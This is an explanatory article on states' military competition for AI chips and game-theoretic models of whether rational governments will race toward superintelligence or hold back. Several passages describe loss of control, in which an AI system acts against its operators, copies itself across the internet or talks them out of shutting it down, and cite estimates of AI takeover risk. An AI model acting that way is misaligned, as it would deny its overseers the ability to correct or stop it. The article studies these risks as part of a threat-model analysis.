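# Military competition for AI chips and whether rational states will hold back from dangerous uses

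## AI chips, arms races and the security dilemma

Military competition for AI chips is the effort of states, above all the United States and China, to obtain the processors that advanced artificial intelligence runs on and to keep them from rivals. Armed forces want the chips for much the same reasons as companies do, but some military uses could be disastrous for the user as well as the enemy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers in a race towards the most capable systems: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

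Researchers disagree about whether rational governments will hold back from dangerous military uses of AI chips. Some expect armed forces to acquire the chips but not seriously deploy them, since a catastrophe would harm them too. Others argue that states will race anyway, that only the threat of sabotage will restrain them, or that only agreements backed by inspections will. The disagreement depends partly on facts about chips and partly on the security dilemma, a theory of mistrust between states that long predates AI.

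### What the chips do and where they come from

AI systems are made up of simple arithmetic operations, and an AI chip is a processor built to carry out very many of them at once. Developers use these chips in fleets. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures a fleet in "H100-equivalents", by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip. A million chips that each do 2.3 times the work of an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

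The computing power of such fleets, or compute, is used both to train models and to run them. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, means using it to answer a question or carry out a task. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but an owner can run many copies of a trained model at once. Sastry and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that running models already took up most of the world's AI compute. Large data centres suit both kinds of work because chips that share a job must keep exchanging results, which is less efficient over longer distances.

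An armed force can use the same site to train a new AI system and then to run a great many AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some seventeen times as many as two years before. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training and the rest to serve its users. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

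Few firms can make the essential components of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, these components come from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and a shortage of any one can hold up everything else. In September 2026, Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's most advanced production was still short of demand. This narrow supply chain is one reason why governments seeking control over AI have focused on chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives other reasons: large numbers of chips are detectable, chips can be counted, and advanced training needs many of them. It adds that better algorithms may reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires, which would make controls on chips less effective over time.

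Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that an adversary can build AI fit for use as a weapon from specialised data and widely available hardware, so danger does not simply grow with compute. They are surely right about many weapons. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, may not need a giant data centre. Their objection is weaker against the worry about loss of control, which concerns the most capable general systems. In what follows, "the most dangerous hardware" therefore means only the largest concentrations of AI chips, when their owners use them to train or run systems that they might not be able to control.

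### Four steps at which a state can hold back

A state can hold back by not acquiring the chips, by acquiring them but not training a dangerous system, by training the system but not deploying it, or by deploying it only as an adviser, so that an officer still chooses whether to fire.

The prediction that armed forces will refrain from *seriously deploying* the most dangerous hardware covers only deployment and delegation. Buying enormous numbers of chips would not refute it, nor would training a dangerous system and never deploying it. This makes the prediction easier to defend but less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent (far more capable than people at almost all cognitive tasks), because afterwards it could copy itself across the internet or talk its operators out of shutting it down. If so, the disaster could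 begin in the laboratory, before any armed force had decided to deploy the system.

Armed forces that are slow at one stage of adopting a technology are not necessarily cautious at the next. Scharre points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that they can move slowly through one stage while rushing another. The American F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

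### Rational is not the same as well informed

A rational state here means a state treated as a single actor that chooses the action it expects to serve its interests best, given what it expects others to do. A state can be rational in this sense even if its expectations are wrong.

The standard example is 1914. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) recounts that the European powers believed whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable lead, so it made sense to hurry. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis remarks that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author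 compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without listing the possibility that neither would.

Governments assessing AI can easily make both kinds of mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two states could look at the same balance of power and each expect to win.

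### Arms race or security dilemma

The phrase "AI arms race" is common but doubtful. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rival states, driven by their military competition and not by domestic causes. Wallace puts ordinary growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre found nothing like this in AI. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, though that figure is now old. His other argument has aged better. He points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most of the investment in it is private. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars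 tend to agree. Many prefer the term "technology race", but accept that an arms race in military applications could take place within it.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", a situation in which what one state does to feel safer makes another less safe, so the other responds in kind. This can happen even if no state is an aggressor. Jervis gives the example of the British navy, which had to be large enough to protect Britain's shipping, but a navy that size threatened every other country with a coast, colonies or trade.

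In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he judges by whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking power, and by whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. Arms races are fed when attacking power is cheaper than the defence needed to offset it, and an advantage in striking first turns a crisis into a war. The second variable is whether a state's offensive preparations look different from its defensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour, for example, but a tank can be used to lead an invasion or stop one. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

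| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: a state can protect itself only by threatening others, and striking first pays | A milder dilemma: states that want only security can often settle on compatible levels of arms |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away |

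Jervis thought the milder dilemma fitted most of history. He could offer only an imaginary example of a world where attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. In it, both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines and both have become very good at hunting submarines. In his scheme, Europe before 1914 was close to the doubly dangerous case as its leaders understood it, but would have been doubly stable had they understood the weapons they had.

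Chips belong in the top row of the table because the same processor can read hospital scans, guide a weapon or train a dangerous system, and a satellite photograph of the building cannot show which it is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions the further difficulty that AI chips may share a site with ordinary computers or be housed inside sensitive military facilities. Jervis observed that states grow most alarmed when a rival builds something with no commercial value, such as a railway to an empty frontier, because only a military purpose can explain it. A large data centre nearly always has a commercial explanation, which can give rivals some comfort, but a government with aggressive plans can offer the same explanation.

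Analysts disagree about whether AI chips favour attack or defence. Some of those whom Rendall and colleagues survey fear that advanced AI could destroy a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, by finding its missile submarines and mobile launchers or by making a rival's missile defence leak-proof. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. In computer security the same tool often helps both sides, since software that finds flaws for the people who repair them also finds flaws for intruders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the overall balance between attack and defence as an open question. This evidence is too weak to show which side AI favours, but governments act on the balance they believe in, as they did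 in 1914, and even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make them quick to attack.

The later steps, deployment and delegation, are much less ambiguous than acquisition. No rival would mistake handing launch decisions to software for a civilian use of AI. But outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can tell who, or what, makes the decisions inside a command post, so they mostly cannot observe these later steps. A state might therefore sincerely hold back from deployment and delegation without reassuring anyone.

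### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem more precise. Suppose two states must each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. In the tables below, a higher number is a better result, and State A's result comes first. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

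| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who are interrogated separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other. Here, if state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they both held back.

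| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. In this game, mutual restraint is the best result for everybody. A does better to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Each side's choice depends on how far it trusts the other, which is why the game is also called the trust dilemma.

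How much A must trust B depends on how badly A fares if it holds back and B does not. On the figures in the table, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. But holding back alone could mean national defeat if the rival gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. If the payoff for holding back alone is therefore minus 7 instead of 0, A needs to be about 89 per cent sure that B will hold back. Jervis illustrates this with a starving hunter, who will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and thinks well of his companions.

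Which of the two games describes AI? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, offer a simple test. Their two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work, and exactly one of them will get there first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If both countries proceed at the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one races, the slower country's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Racing by either country also imposes an expected cost *c* on both, from accidents, misuse or loss of control. A country whose rival is holding back then gains by racing only if

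(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and *x* is a quarter, so that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. That increase is worth 20, a quarter of the 80-point gap between the prizes. If the expected cost of haste is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 30, they are in a stag hunt. Once one country is racing, however, this cost no longer affects the other's choice, because both will bear it either way. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium at any level of danger. Fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable but does not guarantee it.

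When two states face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, each can hold back as long as the other does, because each can threaten to race later if the other doesn't. Abraham and colleagues doubt that this standard result carries over directly, since artificial general intelligence would arrive only once and its arrival would end the game.

Their model also assumes that both countries have the same information and the same estimate of the danger, which they list as one of its limitations. Without this assumption, one government may think it is in a stag hunt while the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The government that sees a prisoner's dilemma will race, and if the other expects this, it will do best to race as well.

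## The case that rational militaries will hold back

No single text makes the whole argument that armed forces will acquire the most dangerous hardware but refrain from seriously deploying it. Its parts come from authors with different aims, some of whom would reject the conclusion. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. A weapon that may turn on its owner has little military value.
2. If a state lost control of the most capable AI, the disaster would strike that state as well as its enemy.
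3. Commanders prize reliability and avoid depending on systems that they cannot predict.
4. A rational state will therefore keep the hardware, which has many safer uses, but will not seriously deploy the systems that could bring on such a disaster.

### How well the premises stand up

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) illustrates a weapon that may turn on its owner with rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates. Each city is determined to get a horse before its enemies do, but nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that people can race even when winning is not in their interest, so the speed at which companies and governments are building AI does not prove that speed is good for them.

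The claim that an unsafe weapon has little military value is too strong if taken literally, because armed forces accept weapons that sometimes kill their own side. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that Patriot missile crews fired on friendly forces in 2003 because they had too much faith in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The Patriot is still in service. An unsafe weapon loses its value only if the expected harm from its turning on its owner outweighs the advantage it brings.

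It therefore matters whether the disaster would reach the AI's owner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence expect the technology to overpower the armed forces of any great power. If such a system got out of control, it could overpower its owner's forces too. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race. This reasoning is sound for AI that powerful, but it doesn't apply to most military AI. A faulty targeting program may kill the wrong people without endangering the state that runs it. A rational state could refuse to deploy the most dangerous systems and still deploy thousands of less dangerous ones.

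Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives the best support for the claim that commanders prize reliability. He argues that armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly, and like to keep full control over anything that can cause mass destruction. Political leaders also dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. He says the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems is a key obstacle to adopting it in the American military. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists the failures that commanders have to worry about: AI models invent facts, handle uncertainty badly and make faulty plans. These failures make today's text-generating models and AI agents highly unsuitable for weapons. Even so, GCSP favours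 strict testing over an outright ban.

Competitive pressure can override a military's preference for reliable systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove how their owners are using them. It says that even a momentary loss of control may be catastrophic in a military setting, but that states may still feel forced to deploy the most advanced AI quickly to keep up with their rivals.

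Commanders can also be wrong about what is reliable. Horowitz says people trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War showed too little trust when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that were ready for use. Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous with AI. He cites experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it. A commander who insists on reliability may therefore still deploy a dangerous system, believing it is safe.

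### Secure nuclear forces and the temptation to automate

Horowitz's central claim is that a nuclear-armed state is less likely to bring AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways when it has more confidence in its second-strike capability. AI offers speed and endurance, such as faster warning of an attack or a submarine that can stay at sea for years without a crew, but it makes those forces somewhat less reliable. A state has little reason to accept lower reliability if it is sure it could retaliate after the worst possible attack, but it may do so if it fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war.

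Horowitz's examples fit the claim. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said that the new B-21 would carry a crew, because he liked having a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle in development that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, so it may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be similarly tempted to automate. These are only a few cases, and he stresses that the evidence is still thin. He is also writing about AI built for particular tasks, so his argument applies more directly to delegating decisions to software than to building superintelligence.

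If Horowitz is right, secure nuclear powers should hold back, but insecure ones may not. Restraint then depends on how secure a state's nuclear forces are, and AI could change that. If AI made a state's mobile launchers and submarines easy to find, as some analysts fear, that state would be more tempted to automate. Horowitz doubts that AI is close to doing this, because launchers would move before a strike arrived and tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors. The type of government also matters, because an autocrat who distrusts his officers may welcome software that leaves fewer people between himself and a nuclear launch.

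### How a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint over superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind calls for a race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a state that races puts itself in grave danger.

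A well-informed rival would see a state's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own existence. Before the system was finished, the rival might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, so the state would not need to race them. The state might hide its progress, but its data centres and electricity use would be very hard to conceal. Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

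If AI can give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control also becomes more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid leap in capability. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, and engineers would have little time to devise new ones. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the same argument, adds that courts might be unable to enforce their rulings against those people.

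Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. They do not try to prove the assumptions they borrow. If AI brings steady military gains instead of a decisive advantage, the catastrophe they describe is less likely, and states have less reason to hold back from ordinary military competition.

They also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. It also thinks China is 20 per cent likely to build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. Building is then less risky than holding back, so the United States builds. Holding back becomes the better choice only if something, such as an agreement, brings the chance that China builds below 10 per cent.

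Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related case by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race raises the risks of war, misuse and loss of control and leaves less time for safety research. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being ahead may not be enough to dominate. A rival that is only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leading model or sabotage the project.

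Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised payoffs give restraint very little support. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a rational state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. For restraint to be rational, mutual restraint has to be worth at least a little more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think no rival is certain to, partly because each side's racing makes the other more likely to start.

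### Building a weapon and using it

States might race to acquire a weapon and still refrain from using it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher who writes as ikaxas, models the difference with nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 point by building them but can then take 2 points from a rival that has none. If both states build them, they reach a standoff and each ends up 1 point worse off.

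| Building nuclear weapons | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had.

Using the weapons is a different game, in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but striking first can somewhat weaken the other side's retaliation.

| Using nuclear weapons | B refrains | B strikes |
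|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −2 by striking, because B will hit back. If B strikes, A gets −4 by striking too and −5 by refraining. This is a stag hunt, and with these payoffs a state should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is more than one in three. If striking first did not weaken the other side's retaliation, neither side would have a reason to strike, even if it expected an attack. This supports Horowitz's view that secure retaliatory forces make restraint easier.

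Together, the two games leave both states heavily armed and at peace. Under the restraint argument, competition for AI chips should end the same way. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, objects that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which a state can build without using. If the danger is loss of control, then building artificial general intelligence is the same action as "firing" it. A state that has held back also cannot retaliate once its rival has a working system.

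Ash's objection is serious. A state can own AI chips without training a dangerous system, just as it can own missiles without launching them. But idle chips do not deter anyone the way missiles do, because training a system would take far longer than launching a missile. And if a system could escape control while still in the laboratory, a promise not to deploy it would come too late. In that case, the comparison with nuclear weapons supports holding back from training, which is more than proponents of restraint usually ask of armed forces.

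### How likely a disaster has to be

The post's reply to Ash is that states do not need to fear retaliation if the system is dangerous enough to whoever builds it. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with a system under control, |*D*| the size of the loss in a disaster, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If neither state builds, each gets 0. A state that builds while its rival holds back can expect

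(1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|.

Neither state gains by breaking mutual restraint if this is 0 or less, which is true when

*q* ≥ *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold is as high as 50 per cent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good, whereas Ash had argued that the chance would need to be well above 50 per cent. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more.

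The threshold tells us when a state that is *certain* of its rival's restraint would hold back too. Real governments are never certain. The post assumes that each state has an even chance of winning if both race, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. On those assumptions, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability of at least

(1 − *q*)*W* / (*q*|*D*|).

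If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, the required confidence is 100 per cent, so any doubt leads to a race. If the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, the required confidence falls to about 44 per cent. Fear of defeat does not affect the threshold for *q*, but it does affect the required confidence, which would rise from 44 to about 71 per cent if losing the race were five times as bad as winning is good.

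One commenter on the post questions whether disaster is so much worse than winning is good. Superintelligence might end ageing, so a leader who builds it quickly could hope to live for a very long time instead of dying within decades. The post's author replies that heads of AI companies may think this way but government leaders probably do not. For anyone who thinks this way, *W* is much larger, so the chance of disaster has to be higher before restraint makes sense.

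### When one state is ahead

The games so far treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower. Each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make its development as safe as possible. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a level of 0.85, so if a racing state wins there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster for everybody.

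A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* now stands for the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Disaster costs both states *C*, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. If a state's own safety level is *s* and its rival's is *r*, its expected payoff is

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

The leader's chance of winning depends on its advantage in capability, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. A slight lead nearly guarantees victory when σ is small, but the odds are closer to even when σ is large. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses is equivalent to having an extra 0.15 of capability.

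Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state from this. Let *Q* be the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice, let *s* be the safety level of a state that races, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state does better to pause, if its rival is pausing, when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1.

It does better to pause even if its rival is racing when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

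The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds".

| World | Stable result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Both think disaster too costly to risk |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | Each will pause only if it expects the other to pause |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader can probably win safely, while the follower needs to take a risk |
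| **Preemption** | Both race | Both fear the rival's victory more than disaster |

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1, the formulas give the following minimum losses from a disaster, as multiples of the prize, at which each state will pause.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| **Either state, when they are level** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Leader, with a lead of 0.2** | At any cost of disaster | 1.4 |
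| **Follower, with the same gap** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the states are evenly matched, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Because this gain is so large, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in the Trust world, where mutual racing is also an equilibrium. If disaster would be twice as bad as victory would be good, a state will pause only if it is about 79 per cent sure that the other will too. If disaster would be five times as bad, 20 per cent is enough.

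Above 8.9, a state should pause even if it knows that its rival is racing. This could not happen in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which a second racer adds no danger once one state is racing. Here, a second racer adds a little danger. If both states race, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If one pauses, that state may still win safely, so the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent. But pausing also lowers its chance of winning from 50 to about 18 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if disaster would be very bad.

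If one state has a lead of 0.2 and the loss from a disaster is twice the value of the prize, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It has little to gain from taking risks, so it pauses. If the leader pauses, the follower would win only 12 per cent of the time by pausing too, but 38 per cent by racing. Even after allowing for the risk of disaster, racing raises the follower's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader still does better to pause when it expects the follower to race, with an expected payoff of 0.51 instead of 0.45. This is the Subversion world, in which only the leader holds back as the restraint argument predicts, and the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent.

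A lead can also make restraint more secure. With the same gap of 0.2, once the harm from disaster exceeds 3.6 times the value of the prize, the follower will pause if the leader does, and the leader will pause in any case, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. For evenly matched states, the harm would have to reach 8.9 times the prize's value for the same to hold.

Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize also favour restraint. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a dash for victory is less likely to succeed. If σ stays at 0.1 but the winner's advantage is 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

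These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The 15 per cent risk is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues draw from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The model also links speed to danger, so a state that takes fewer risks gains less by racing. If the risk were 5 per cent, mutual restraint between evenly matched states would be an equilibrium only if they considered disaster at least about 2.9 times as bad as the prize is good, instead of 1.6 times.

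Each state in the model is also a single actor that moves only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments contain parties and officials with their own aims, such as winning the next election. They also expect that, in a game with many moves, pausing would stop being rational once further safety work brought smaller gains than getting ahead of the rival. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence in the end, but safely. Giving up superintelligence for good would be a larger sacrifice than pausing.

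### The cost that leaders perceive

In all these models, leaders' choices depend on how bad they *believe* a disaster would be, and reasonable people have disagreed about this before. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any risk of ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote the opposite view from the Cold War, "Better dead than Red", and a warning that officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as disaster has a *C* of 0 when the winner takes everything, and will race against an evenly matched rival whatever the rival does.

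Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and the AI safety institutes governments have since founded. This is good evidence of public concern but weak evidence of what a president or a general would give up to avoid a disaster. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that dismissed superintelligence altogether would have no reason to race for it, but one that believed in its benefits and dismissed only its danger would probably race, even if the danger were great.

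## The case that rational states will race anyway

A government can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still conclude that it has to hurry. If it slows down alone, its rival will probably carry on, leaving the world almost as dangerous as before. The government would also seem certain to fall behind, which can worry it more than a disaster that is only possible.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, gives a stark version of this argument. It describes the United States and China as trapped in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. No company would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but according to the article states would, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, which makes it rational to ignore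 the risk.

The last step is a mistake, because a country destroyed in a disaster is no better off if its rival is destroyed too. A rational government can discount only the part of the danger that its own choice doesn't affect. Suppose the chance of disaster is zero if neither country races, 20 per cent if one does and 22 per cent if both do. A government that expects its rival to race adds only 2 percentage points by joining in, and may well accept them for a much better chance of winning. If the rival is holding back, racing would create the whole 20-point risk. The argument for racing is therefore strong when the rival seems bound to race and much weaker otherwise.

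Some officials put speed first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI system's aims differ from those of its operators.

### How competition wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careless a race to build the first powerful AI could become. Several teams compete, each with a random capability *c* that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

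A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, so a team can win by skimping on safety. When µ is large, the most capable team will usually win even if it is careful.

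The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams keep cutting their precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

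*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win. Carelessness harms a team only if it wins, so the expected harm shrinks as teams join, while the gain from taking a risk stays the same. If µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams will take full precautions. With three teams the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, and with five it is 60 per cent.

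If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the runner-up has to accept a safety level of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake. When enmity (*e*) is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front. Extra teams increase the risk here too, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. With µ at 2, the average lead is 0.67 between two teams and 0.33 among five.

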